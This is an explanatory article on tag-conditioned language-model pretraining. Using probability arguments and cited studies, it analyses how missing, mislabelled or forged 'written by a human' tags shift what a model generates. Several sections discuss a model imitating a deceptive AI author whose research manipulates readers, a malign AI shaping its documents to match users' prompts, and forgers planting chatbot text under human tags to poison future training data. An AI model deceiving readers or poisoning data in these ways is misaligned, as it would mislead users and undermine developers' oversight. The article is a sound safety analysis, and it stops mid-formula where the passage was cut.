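# How Wrong Metadata Tags Affect Language Models Pretrained on Tagged Documents

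## Tags in pretraining and the ways a tag can be wrong

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It acquires most of this ability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, from a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code. These documents usually come without metadata, so only the wording distinguishes a meme about a company's chief executive from a biography of the same person. Some developers therefore put a short piece of metadata before each document, such as the website's address, the source's name, the type of author or a quality score. This metadata is called a tag, and training a model to predict each document given its tag is called tag-conditioned pretraining.

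After training, a user can put a tag before a prompt to get text that resembles the documents behind that tag. The tag the user relies on, such as "written by a human", is the trusted tag. Its reliability depends on how accurately the documents were sorted before training. If some of the documents tagged "written by a human" came from a chatbot, the tag will also produce some chatbot text. This raises the questions of how quickly the steering weakens as wrong tags accumulate, and whether a few forged tags could do disproportionate harm. No published experiment appears to vary the share of wrong tags in pretraining with URLs, so the answers have to come from probability theory and from experiments on related problems.

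### How a tag enters training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, set out the standard arrangement. The probability of a whole document x, with tokens x₁ to xₙ, is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Over many documents, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text. For example, if "mat" follows a certain phrase 30% of the time, the best prediction for "mat" is 0.3.

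Adding a tag c changes this scheme very little. Each prediction depends on the tag as well as the preceding tokens, so p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c). The model now has to match the frequencies among documents with that tag.

The best-documented modern recipe is MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), which Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line come before each document. The tag includes only the site's domain name. The loss covers only the document's tokens, so the model can use the tag to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the tag itself. Gao and colleagues left the tag's tokens out of the loss because including them slightly hurt later performance in preliminary trials.

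The last 10% of training, the cooldown, uses documents without tags. It continues the same run, keeping the learning-rate schedule and optimizer state. In the main experiment, which trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, the cooldown took the last 16 billion tokens. It is needed because a model that has seen only tagged text does badly on untagged prompts. Without the cooldown, the average score on ten benchmark tasks was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. With it, MeCo matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more data.

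A model has to learn what a tag such as "en.wikipedia.org" means from its training data. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the benchmark average did not change, which suggests that tags help training mainly by grouping documents. The words in a tag also matter at generation, since an invented address with a suitable name can steer a MeCo model. But for a tag that appears thousands of times in the training data, most of the meaning has to come from the documents that carry it, so putting the tag on the wrong documents changes what it means to the model.

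### From control codes to metadata strings

The idea goes back at least to 2019, when Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model, on text that began with "control codes". Most codes named a source or domain, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a blade coming through a hole and a scream when the code was for horror, and about a contented customer and a rating of four when it was for reviews. For one large collection of web pages, the code was the page's full URL, so users could request a particular subject or date by making up a URL.

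According to Gao and colleagues, other groups later tried timestamps, languages and scores from a model that rates text for human preferences. Since MeCo, researchers have mostly argued about which metadata are useful. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores speed up training about as much as URLs do, but coarse categories do not. With the fine-grained scores, training on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* finds that only URLs speed up training and that quality scores have no clear benefit. Differences in how fine-grained the scores are may explain part of the disagreement. In *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text and questions whose answers depend on the country, keeping URLs and geographic labels during pretraining gave a modest but consistent gain.

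Some large production models have also been trained with tags. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens of text. Each training example begins with a human-readable string that gives the content type (code, book, paper or web), the language, the domain and the source. Unlike MeCo, StepFun included the metadata in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, so the model also learned to predict the tags. After that, StepFun masked the tags from the loss but kept them in the input, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use them.

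### Why a wrong author tag could matter for safety

A mislabelled recipe site does little harm. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises a more serious worry. It treats a language model as a predictor of whatever text its data collection would pick up, and asks how one could safely get very capable work from the model, such as research on making AI systems safe. Its basic proposal is to have the model predict capable humans.

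The model may imitate a different author. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from an exceptional human player in 1990, but almost certainly from a machine in 2022. Similarly, an AI author becomes more probable as a prompt calls for better work, and that probability starts higher when the training data contain more AI text. For example, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, ended an essay on the future of AI with the remark that an AI writer had written it, though they concede that later training may have biased the model toward such remarks. They consider an AI author dangerous because the model could imitate a deceptive AI, whose "research" serves to manipulate its readers.

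The tag "written by a human" is meant to rule out this possibility. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar approach, training on text marked with its date and URL, so that a user could ask for a post on a particular research forum and get a serious attempt instead of a parody from some other site. They caution against relying on this too heavily, because metadata is "still just an observation—one that could be faked or mislabelled", and a model that expects mislabelling may keep some doubt about any tag. They therefore want developers to commit in advance to genuine metadata, in a way that is obvious to the model. They accept false tags in prompts, as long as false tags never appear in training.

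They also consider removing all AI text from the training data, in the hope that the model will learn never to predict it. They object that if any AI text gets through, the rule "never predict AI text" no longer fits the data, so the model is unlikely to learn it. The same objection applies to a human-author tag, because it filters by label instead of by deletion.

The objection seems too strong if taken literally, because it implies that a single wrong tag would be fatal. A model that matches frequencies can learn that something happens rarely, as well as that it never happens. Whether "rarely" is good enough depends partly on how many answers people sample. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each run has an independent chance p of imitating a deceptive AI, we should expect the first such imitation after about 1/p runs. The answer also depends on whether the wrong tags are on exactly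 the kind of strong work that users will request. Nobody has tested these arguments on a model capable enough for the danger to arise.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), puts the share at one in ten, based on a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July. The two studies use different samples and measure slightly different things, since Pew's figure is for pages that show signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. By either estimate, a developer who labeled every page in a fresh crawl of the web "written by a human" would be wrong for at least a tenth of them.

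Before anyone can count the errors in a tag that marks documents as human-written, the developer has to decide what "human-written" means. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) separates the source of the ideas from the source of the prose, which gives four cases: fully human, fully AI, human ideas in AI prose, and AI ideas in human prose. A chatbot's edits to the spelling and style of a person's essay probably matter little for Hubinger and colleagues' concern. It matters much more when a person writes up a chatbot's plan in their own words, and a detector that looks only at style will miss it. Hubinger and colleagues raise an extreme version of this case, in which a malign AI gets people to write what it wants.

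### Missing tags, random errors, systematic errors and forgeries

Suppose the trusted tag is "written by a human" and a developer has defined what that means. The tag can still fail in several ways, and the damage depends on how it fails.

The tag may be missing. For example, a gardener's human-written blog post from 2009 about slugs might enter the training data with no author tag or with the tag "unknown". The trusted tag then has one fewer good example, but it isn't attached to any bad ones. Gao and colleagues deliberately created this situation by keeping only the most common 0.2% of URLs, which covered about 42% of the text, and marking all the others "unknown". The benchmark average fell by 0.3 points.

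The same omission is worse when the tag is a warning. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an automatic scorer looks for unsafe passages, and the training program inserts a special warning token throughout the ones it finds. Safe text never gets the token, so a missing token implies that a passage is safe. An unsafe passage that the scorer overlooks is therefore in effect labelled safe.

A random error is a wrong tag that falls on documents of one kind regardless of their content. For example, a chatbot's recipe for lentil soup might get the human tag because a row in the metadata file was misaligned. A chatbot's guide to income tax would have got the same tag if it had been in that row, so nothing in the recipe would help a model predict the error.

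A systematic error repeatedly affects the same recognizable kind of document. For example, a detector might work well on essays and news but tag nearly any document consisting mostly of formulas as human. Chatbot-written proofs in number theory would then consistently get the human tag, and a model could learn that, among documents tagged human, essays come from people and proofs often come from machines. Tagging by website also produces systematic errors. The blogger kaztaira (2026), in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査*, gives Pew's figures by type of address, with signs of AI writing on 9.4% of .com pages and 0.8% of .gov pages. By these figures, a rule that tagged every page on both as human would be wrong nearly twelve times as often on .com pages.

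Unlike the other failures, a forgery is a wrong tag that someone caused on purpose. For example, a person might have a chatbot write a guide to computer security, then publish it under a retired engineer's name on a site whose pages automatically receive the human tag, hoping that future models will learn from it. The forger chooses the pattern of wrong tags, and can scatter the documents so that they look like random errors or concentrate them around one rare phrase.

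How a tag is produced affects which of these failures to expect. A crawler usually records a page's URL correctly, even when the URL is a poor guide to the author. Tags from a detector tend to have systematic errors because the detector misjudges certain kinds of text. Tags that publishers declare themselves are open to forgery. One Internet-Draft proposes metadata that would mark content as human-generated or AI-generated, so that developers could leave AI text out of their training data. The draft is a working document, not a standard, circulated through the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its scheme would spare developers much guesswork, but a publisher with an interest in how its content is labeled could lie.

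### Flip rate and wrong share

"1% of the tags are wrong" can mean two different things. The flip rate is the chance that a document of a given true kind receives the wrong tag. The wrong share is the fraction of documents carrying a given tag that should not carry it. Audits of a detector usually report something like a flip rate, but the wrong share is what shapes the model's predictions after the trusted tag.

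Tags can be 99% accurate overall even when half of the trusted tags are wrong. This happens if 10,000 documents in a corpus of one million deserve the trusted tag and 1% of the documents in each group are mislabelled. Of the 10,000 deserving documents, 9,900 keep the tag and 100 lose it. Of the other 990,000, 9,900 gain it. The trusted tag is then on 19,800 documents, half of which don't deserve it.

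The general rule is ordinary probability and needs no experiment. Let d be the share of the corpus that deserves the tag, f the flip rate among undeserving documents and g the flip rate among deserving ones. Then

wrong share = (1 − d)·f / [(1 − d)·f + d·(1 − g)]

With equal flip rates for both kinds of document, the results are as follows.

| Share of corpus that deserves the tag | Wrong share at a 1% flip rate | Wrong share at a 0.1% flip rate |
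|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

A detector's mistakes affect a broad tag less than a narrow one. If three quarters of the corpus is human-written and the detector errs 1% of the time in each direction, only about one in 300 documents tagged as human-written is tagged wrongly. With a narrow tag, such as one for peer-reviewed papers or for authors whose identity someone has checked, the wrong share is much higher at the same error rate, because few documents qualify and almost all the rest of the corpus can be tagged by mistake. If 1% of the corpus qualifies, keeping the wrong share at 1% means mistakenly tagging only about one in 10,000 of the documents that don't qualify.

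Missing tags also affect the wrong share, through g. If half of the documents that deserve the tag in the example lacked it, there would be 9,900 wrong tags and only 5,000 right ones, raising the wrong share from 50% to 66%. Missing tags are harmless when no tags are wrong, but otherwise they leave fewer correctly tagged documents to offset the errors.

These figures are document counts, but the training loss is summed over tokens. If the wrongly tagged documents are longer than the genuine ones, as chatbot text easily can be, their weight in training is larger than their share of the documents.

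## What a model learns from a partly wrong tag

Let ε, the tag's wrong share, be the fraction of documents with a trusted tag that should not have it. Probability theory alone tells us what an ideally trained model would write after that tag. Here "ideally" means that the model has unlimited data and capacity, the user samples from its predictions without altering them, nobody trains it further, and the tag's meaning comes only from the documents that carry it. Experiments can then show how far real models depart from this ideal.

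### The ideal outcome is a mixture

Let p(x) be the probability of document x among the rightly tagged documents, and q(x) its probability among the wrongly tagged ones. Someone who picks a tagged document at random gets a rightly tagged one with probability 1 − ε and a wrongly tagged one with probability ε. The frequency of x behind the tag is therefore

m(x) = (1 − ε)·p(x) + ε·q(x)

Any mismatch between a model's probabilities and these frequencies raises its average loss by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the model with the lowest possible loss generates text from the mixture m. The loss is computed the same way for correctly and wrongly tagged documents, so training cannot favor p.

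Researchers had already found this result for image generators. Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, studied generators trained to fool a second network. If the networks are large enough, the best generator reproduces the mislabelled data, including images from classes the user did not ask for. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, derived the same result for diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step.

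Both papers assume random error, but the formula also holds for systematic error as long as q describes the documents that got the wrong tag. When errors fall at random on chatbot text, q describes chatbot text in general, but if a detector misses only chatbot-written proofs, q describes only those proofs.

When the model generates a document from the tag alone, the document is of the wrong kind with probability ε, so the frequency of any feature of the output shifts in proportion to ε. Suppose 2% of human documents and 30% of chatbot documents end with a list of takeaways. If 10% of the human tags are wrong, the model will write such a list in 4.8% of the documents it generates after that tag, which is 2.8 percentage points too many. At 5%, the excess is 1.4 points. Even a small share of wrong tags therefore has some effect, but a share of 1% cannot change the frequency of any feature by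 more than one percentage point over unprompted samples.

In the ideal case, document length does not affect what the model learns from a tag. Long documents contribute more tokens to the loss, but each has only one beginning, and an ideal model matches the frequencies at every position separately. Length does matter when the model cannot learn everything in the data.

### The mixture shows up as whole documents

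With a wrong share of 10%, an ideal model writes about one document in ten like a chatbot, rather than one sentence in ten of every document. This is because it adjusts the weights of the human and chatbot distributions after each token it writes. Suppose the weights start at 90% human and 10% chatbot, and the model happens to write an opening phrase that is nine times as common in the chatbot documents. The weights are now equal. After a second such phrase, the chatbot distribution has 90% of the weight, and the rest of the document will most likely read like a chatbot's. In the other nine documents out of ten, the weight shifts toward the human distribution.

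*Blink of an eye*, a 2025 paper on generative models, uses the term "critical window" for the short stretch in which an output passes from the general mixture to one part of it.

There is good experimental evidence that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do this kind of reweighting. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose true probabilities they could calculate. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three equally likely families of sources, and no label identified the family. The ideal predictor averages the three families' predictions, weighting each family by how well it fits the sequence so far. After four tokens, two four-layer transformers predicted only 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits worse than the ideal.

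Another of their experiments bears on whether a model learns the starting weights themselves. They trained one transformer on sequences of tosses from coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on tosses from coins with every possible bias. When both predicted tosses of the 20% and 80% coins, the first did better by 2.293 bits over 256 tosses, close to the 2.290 expected from probability theory. The first transformer had learned how common each kind of coin was in training and gave that knowledge the right weight in its predictions.

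These results support the mixture formula, but only for evenly balanced mixtures, where each family made up a third of the data or each coin made up half. With a wrong share of 1%, a model has to learn a much more lopsided weight. The same check is also impossible on ordinary language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that the correct answer is unknown there, so nobody can tell exact probabilistic inference from a good rule of thumb.

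### Why the loss hardly reveals a wrong tag

Developers follow the loss to see whether training is going well, and a partly wrong tag barely changes it. Since m(x) is always at least (1 − ε)·p(x),

−log m(x) ≤ −log p(x) − log(1 − ε)

The left side is the loss on a document for the model trained with the partly wrong tag, and −log p(x) is the loss for a model whose tag was always right. The errors therefore add at most −log(1 − ε) to the total loss on a correctly tagged document, regardless of its length. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* derives the general version for data compression, where encoding data with a mixture takes at most −log(weight) more than encoding it with one of the mixture's components, where the weight is that component's.

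If 10% of the documents with a tag are mislabeled, the limit is 0.105 nats (the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm), or about 0.0001 nats per token in a 1,000-token document. Even if 90% were mislabeled, the limit would be 2.3 nats, or 0.0023 per token.

Differences this small are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss when the same small model is trained repeatedly with only the random seed changed. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. A tag that was wrong nine times in ten would raise the loss on the right documents by less than one standard deviation. To detect an increase of 0.0001 at two standard errors, a developer would need roughly 5,000 runs with right tags and another 5,000 with wrong ones, if all the seeds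 were independent.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found differences of more than 0.001 between seeds in a 124-million-parameter model. Both models are small, and the variation may well be lower in large ones, but it would have to fall about 25-fold to equal the effect of a 10% wrong share.

Benchmark scores are not much better suited to the job, because a multiple-choice test does not measure whose writing the output resembles. Scores also vary by chance, and Gao and colleagues ran each of their MeCo configurations only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of an ordinary run with three different sets of data, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Complete reruns would probably vary more, since these three shared the first 90% of training.

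Models with nearly the same average loss can also behave very differently. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial grammars with different amounts of metadata. When they tested the models without metadata, the losses differed by no more than about 0.0005 at every position they listed, but the models differed sharply in how often they completed a short prompt grammatically.

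The loss is much more informative on documents that don't match their tag. Suppose a developer puts the tag "written by a human" before a known chatbot document of 1,000 tokens, and the loss on this document is 0.1 nats per token higher under the human distribution than under the chatbot distribution. If the tag was always right in training, the ideal loss on the document is 100 nats higher than under the chatbot distribution. If 1% of the tags were wrong, the ideal loss is higher by at most −log(0.01), or 4.6 nats. The two cases therefore differ by at least 95 nats, which is easy to detect.

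In principle, one could also calculate the wrong share this way. When errors are random and the document is clearly a chatbot's, m(x) is almost exactly ε·q(x), so the loss after the human tag exceeds the loss after a reliable chatbot tag by −log ε. A gap of 4.6 nats would indicate a wrong share of 1%, and a gap of 6.9 nats a wrong share of 0.1%. This holds in the ideal case, but a real model's predictions might not be accurate enough for the calculation to work.

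### What a prompt does to the error

Users rarely sample with the tag alone. They add a prompt, and the prompt is further evidence about which kind of document this is. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an ideal model continues it as a wrongly tagged document:

odds = ε/(1 − ε) × q(prompt)/p(prompt)

Here q(prompt) is the probability that a wrongly tagged document begins with the prompt, and p(prompt) is that probability for a correctly tagged document. The first factor depends only on the tag's errors, and the second only on the prompt.

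The same tag can be almost perfectly reliable for one prompt and nearly useless for another. If 1% of the documents with a tag are wrongly tagged, the first factor is 1/99. When the prompt is 1,000 times as likely among the rightly tagged documents, the odds of a continuation of the wrong kind are 1 to 99,000, which is negligible. When the prompt is 1,000 times as likely among the wrongly tagged documents, the odds are about 10 to 1, a 91% chance.

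| How many times likelier the prompt is among wrongly tagged documents | Wrong share 0.1% | Wrong share 1% | Wrong share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Prompts easily reach a ratio of 1,000 because the evidence multiplies. If a prompt has ten independent features, each only twice as common in chatbot text as in human text, the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a ratio of 1,000 requires an average difference of just 0.07 nats per token. A long prompt can therefore outweigh the tag in either direction, while a short one usually leaves the probability that the tag is wrong close to the overall share of wrong tags.

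Na and colleagues proved a closely related result for images. Even when the labelling errors are random, the weight each true class should get depends on the image. In their toy example with two classes, 20% of the labels are wrong. Early in generation, when the picture is mostly noise, the weights are close to 80% and 20% almost everywhere. Near the end, when the picture is nearly complete, they are close to 0% or 100%. The half-finished picture acts like a prompt because it settles which class is being generated. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part, and note that a prompt can greatly change the two weights.

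### Asking for work that few people could have written

Hubinger and colleagues worry about prompts that ask for exceptionally strong research. The unfavorable direction matters most for these prompts because they may be much more likely under q than under p.

Suppose that 10 million documents carry the human tag but AI systems wrote 1% of them, leaving 9.9 million human documents and 100,000 AI documents. Suppose also that one in a million of the human documents is a correct proof of a hard research problem, compared with one in a thousand of the AI documents. The tagged documents then include about 10 such proofs by people and 100 by AI systems. If the user's prompt establishes that the document is such a proof, an ideal model will continue it as an AI's work 91% of the time, even though people wrote 99% of the documents with the tag.

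The 91% is the local wrong share, which is the wrong share counted only among the tagged documents that match the prompt:

local wrong share = ε·q(prompt) / [(1 − ε)·p(prompt) + ε·q(prompt)]

The local wrong share, rather than ε, determines how well the tag works for a given request. Its average over all tagged documents is ε, the overall wrong share. An overall share of 1% can mean that the local share is 1% everywhere, or that it is close to zero for most requests and very high for a few.

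An ordinary audit would usually miss the problem in this example. If the developer checked 10,000 randomly chosen documents with the human tag, they would find about 100 errors and correctly report that 1% of the tags are wrong. But only 110 of the 10 million documents are proofs of this kind, so about nine in ten such audits would include none of them.

The tag reduces the problem only slightly. If a quarter of all the documents in the corpus were by AI systems and the user gave no tag, the same prompt would lead to an AI continuation 99.7% of the time. The tag lowers this to 91%. Lowering it to 1% would require a wrong share of about one in 100,000. When both shares are small, the tolerable wrong share is roughly the tolerable local wrong share divided by the ratio q(prompt)/p(prompt).

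The tag can work better or worse than in this example, depending on which documents the detector gets wrong. The example assumes random error, under which AI-written proofs get the human tag as often as other AI text does. If the detector's errors are all on recipes, q(prompt) is practically zero for proofs and the tag works very well for them. If the errors are all on mathematics, and mathematics makes up 2% of the documents behind the tag, AI systems wrote half of the tagged mathematics and none of the other tagged documents.

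Requesting strong work in a prompt also has a different effect from showing evidence of it. Many people have written documents called "A proof of the Riemann hypothesis", and most of them are wrong. A prompt with only that title may well be likelier under p than under q, in which case the model will continue as a human author, but probably a bad one. The ratio counts against the tag when the prompt contains evidence of quality, such as ten pages of excellent mathematics or a note that experts have checked the result.

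Filtering the model's outputs has the same effect as such a prompt. If a user samples thousands of proofs and keeps those that pass a checker, the odds that a kept proof is AI-style are ε/(1 − ε) times the ratio of the AI-style pass rate to the human-style pass rate. If ε is 1% and AI-style proofs pass 1,000 times as often as human-style ones, about 91% of the kept proofs will be AI-style, even though the prompt was neutral.

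A user could try to make a human author more probable by adding details that suggest one, such as a named researcher or a date before capable AI existed. According to the formula, this helps whenever the details are more likely under p than under q. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a malign AI knows which observations users will put in their prompts, it can make its documents match them. Each added detail then makes p(prompt) smaller while q(prompt) stays close to 1, so beyond some point more detail makes the AI author more probable.

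### Limited data and capacity

A real model has a limited number of parameters, and it may lower its loss most by using none of them on a rare kind of document. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the mix, and it began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model lowers its loss more by using its capacity on the web text.

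If wrongly tagged documents behaved like these biographies, a small number of them could have no effect on a model, and its error would be below ε. There would then be something like a safe threshold, but it falls as models grow, so it would protect the most capable models least.

The comparison probably also makes the protection look stronger than it is. The biographies were hundreds of thousands of separate sets of facts that appeared nowhere else. Chatbot text is usually plentiful elsewhere in the corpus under other tags, so the model has to learn q anyway. It then only has to learn how often q turns up behind the trusted tag, which is a single number when errors are random. Training pushes strongly toward learning this number, because a model that gave chatbot text no extra weight behind the human tag would have a large loss on every wrongly tagged document, as in the 95-nat calculation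 above. For a systematic error, the model also has to learn where the errors fall, which takes more data and capacity.

Limited data can reduce the error in another way. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested models on artificial languages with known probabilities. The models gave too little probability to sequences from the language, especially rare ones, and too much to ill-formed sequences. A rare component such as q might therefore get less than its share. But some of the missing probability would go to garbled text, so the user would not necessarily get more documents of the right kind. These were early models, and the size of the effect could be quite different in current ones.

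Long outputs depart further from the ideal. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured how unpredictable a model's text becomes as it gets longer. The unpredictability per token stays about constant in human text, but it rises steadily in text from pretrained models with no further training, because small mistakes become part of the context for later tokens. The models ranged from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, and on ordinary prose the larger ones were barely more stable. Text that has degraded in this way belongs to neither p nor q, so the formula describes the start of a long output better than its end.

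Higuchi and colleagues found that models trained with metadata were poor at working out the hidden source from very short prompts. If such models are also poor at inferring that a tag is wrong, their actual error after a short prompt will be closer to ε than the local wrong share is. This lowers the error where the local wrong share is high and raises it where the share is low.

### Sampling at another temperature

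The mixture result assumes that the user samples each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, but people often adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard definition, which raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures make likely tokens more likely, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature is a common way to reduce the incoherence that Cao and colleagues measured, but it also makes the text less varied.

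In the simplest case, a lower temperature suppresses a 1% error. If human documents always begin with one token and chatbot documents with another, the probabilities of those tokens are 99% and 1%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which reduces the chance of a chatbot document to about 0.01%.

The result reverses if human writing is more varied than chatbot writing. Suppose that human documents have 990 different openings, each with a probability of 0.1%, while chatbot documents all share one opening, with a probability of 1%. The chatbot opening is then the most likely one. Its share rises from 1% to 9% at a temperature of 0.5, and at 0 the model always uses it. Real chatbot text is less uniform than this, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Cao and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions makes their text more predictable,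 and most AI text on the web presumably comes from such models.

A lower temperature therefore favors whichever kind of document has the most probable individual tokens at the point where the two kinds diverge. When the local wrong share is high, a lower temperature also raises it further, because q is already the larger part of the mixture. The experimental evidence is inconclusive, since *Blink of an eye* varied the temperature for three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and found no consistent relationship with the number or length of critical windows. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, which raises a small error in the simple two-token case (from 1% to 9% at t = 2) and produces more nonsense. Guidance, which exaggerates the tag's effect on each prediction, changes the mixture differently from temperature.

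### Training after pretraining

Most people use models that have had further training on examples of good answers or on rewards for them. This can shift the mixture by a large factor. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, the best outcome is known exactly. Each document gets a probability proportional to

m(x) · exp(reward(x)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly count this kind of training as another way of conditioning a model, alongside prompts.

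If the wrongly tagged documents all score one point higher than the others and β is 0.2, their odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so a wrong share of 1% becomes an error of 60%. If they score one point lower, the error falls to 0.007%. Whether the error grows or shrinks therefore depends on what the reward favors. Rewarding correct solutions to hard problems would tend to bring out an AI author, for the same reason that a prompt full of excellent mathematics does. Training on carefully checked human answers, each preceded by the trusted tag, would have the opposite effect.

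However, the formula may be inaccurate for real fine-tuned models. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model is still well described as a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models predicted human text less well than the originals did, so at least some of the learned frequencies had changed. Further training without tags could also weaken the tag's effect, making the user's error closer to the overall share of AI text than to ε.

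### Generalizing from what the tag means

The last assumption is that the model treats the tag as an arbitrary symbol and learns its meaning only by counting. This wouldn't matter with unlimited data, because the counts would override any other expectation, but it matters when data are scarce, and strong work is rare by definition. In the example above, only 110 of the 10 million tagged documents were proofs of the relevant kind, too few for a model to estimate the local share of wrong tags without also using similar documents.

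Borrowing from other documents can lower the error. The words "written by a human" appear throughout the corpus in their ordinary sense, and millions of documents with the tag fit that sense. A model might extend this pattern to difficult proofs and continue them in a human style more often than the 110 examples warrant. It would then learn the rule the developer intended and treat the exceptions as noise.

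Generalization can also raise the error. If a detector misses chatbot-written number theory, a model might generalize the mistake to algebra, where all the tags were right. It might also learn that the tag is unreliable for anything that looks machine-written. This second generalization fits the data better than the intended rule because it accounts for both the right and wrong tags.

When a prompt asks for work better than anything in the corpus, there are no examples to count, so the model has to extrapolate both p(prompt) and q(prompt), and the result depends on how it extends each of them. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor would give some probability to a superhuman AI author even if no such AI had written any of its training data, because it could infer from the data that one might exist. If they are right, removing every wrong tag would not bring the error to zero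 for these requests. A less sophisticated model might instead extend the human tag to superhuman work because the tag has always gone with human-sounding prose. Neither possibility follows from the mixture formula, which takes p and q as given.

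## Why classifiers tolerate wrong labels better than generators do

According to the mixture formula, a model trained on partly wrong tags reproduces the errors in proportion to their share. This seems to conflict with decades of research in which programs learned the right answer even though many of their training labels were wrong. Deep networks trained on badly labelled images still classify new images well. Language models keep learning when half of the tokens they are trained to predict are garbage, and a little corruption even improves some image generators. One could argue from these results that random mistakes cancel out given enough data, so a few percent of wrong tags should do no harm.

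Most of the evidence behind this argument is sound, but nearly all of it concerns classifiers, corrupted text or output quality. People who use tags need to know whether the output matches the tag.

### Random flips and malicious errors

The classic result on random mistakes comes from Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They consider a learner that must find a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples, such as a customs official learning to recognize smugglers. Each label has the same chance η of being flipped, independently of the others. A rule that is wrong in a fraction d of cases disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is flipped:

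disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, and the learner can succeed by choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements. But the errors multiply the correct rule's lead by 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the data requirement grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². By this formula, a flip rate of 10% requires 1.6 times as much data as error-free labels, 25% requires 4 times, 40% requires 25 times and 49% requires 2,500 times.

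This guarantee depends on every example having the same flip rate. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample with two items, a and b, whose correct label is "yes". Item a makes up 10% of the examples and has a flip rate of 60%, while b makes up 90% and has a flip rate of 48%. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The wrong rule, which accepts b and rejects a, disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner picks it even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong. Systematic errors in tags can have the same effect. If a detector mislabels most chatbot-written proofs, a classifier trained on its labels will learn to label such proofs human-written, however accurate the detector is on everything else.

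Malicious errors are much harder to overcome. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary replace each example with probability η. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and can substitute any example at all. Suppose that two candidate rules differ over two sorts of item, u and w. One rule accepts u and rejects w, and the other does the reverse. If a fraction a of the genuine positive examples are of the disputed sort that the correct rule accepts, the adversary can add equally many of the other sort. The data then look the same whichever rule is correct. This takes an error rate of

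η = a/(1 + a)

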